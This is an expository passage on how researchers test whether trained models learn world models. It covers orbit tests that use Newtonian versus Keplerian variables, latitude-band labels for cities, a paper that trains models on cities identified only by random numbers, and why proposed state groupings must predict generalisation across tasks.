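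The result of the orbit test can depend on which variables are used to describe a planet's state. If the sun's mass is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on it, and vice versa, so Newton's and Kepler's variables describe the same states. In the version of the test with a finite number of states, either set would give the same result. But the orbit test used labels that were linear functions of Newton's variables, and these are generally not linear functions of Kepler's. A model that had learned Kepler's description perfectly could therefore generalise badly on them. The original model may instead have generalised badly because it had learned distance poorly, but the test cannot distinguish the two explanations.

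To test for latitude, a researcher could divide the globe into bands five degrees wide, assign an invented label to each band, and fine-tune a language model on a few cities. If the model generalises by latitude, it should give Paris the same label as Vancouver, which is in the same band, and a different label from Nice, which is in the band to the south. A model that relied on regional associations would probably give Paris and Nice the same label. That result would show that the model doesn't generalise by latitude, but it could still encode a lot of geographic information. The researcher could then repeat the test with labels assigned by country or climate.

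Real city names bring their word associations into such a test. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) avoids this by training models on geometry problems about 5,075 real cities identified only by random numbers. The numbers don't indicate location, so a model has to learn the map from the problems. The paper also adds 100 invented cities in an Atlantic region called Atlantis to test the models beyond their training data.

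Researchers need a limit on which states they can propose, because they can find a grouping of the inputs that fits any set of predictions after the fact, just as an unrestricted mapping can fit any algorithm to any network that solves the task. Calling such a grouping the model's world model explains nothing unless a grouping found on one set of tasks also predicts how the model generalises on others. Grouping inputs by legal next moves meets a modest version of this requirement, since it helps to explain the errors of five kinds of network on both Othello and the line. Nobody has yet found a set of variables that does the same for the orbit model.
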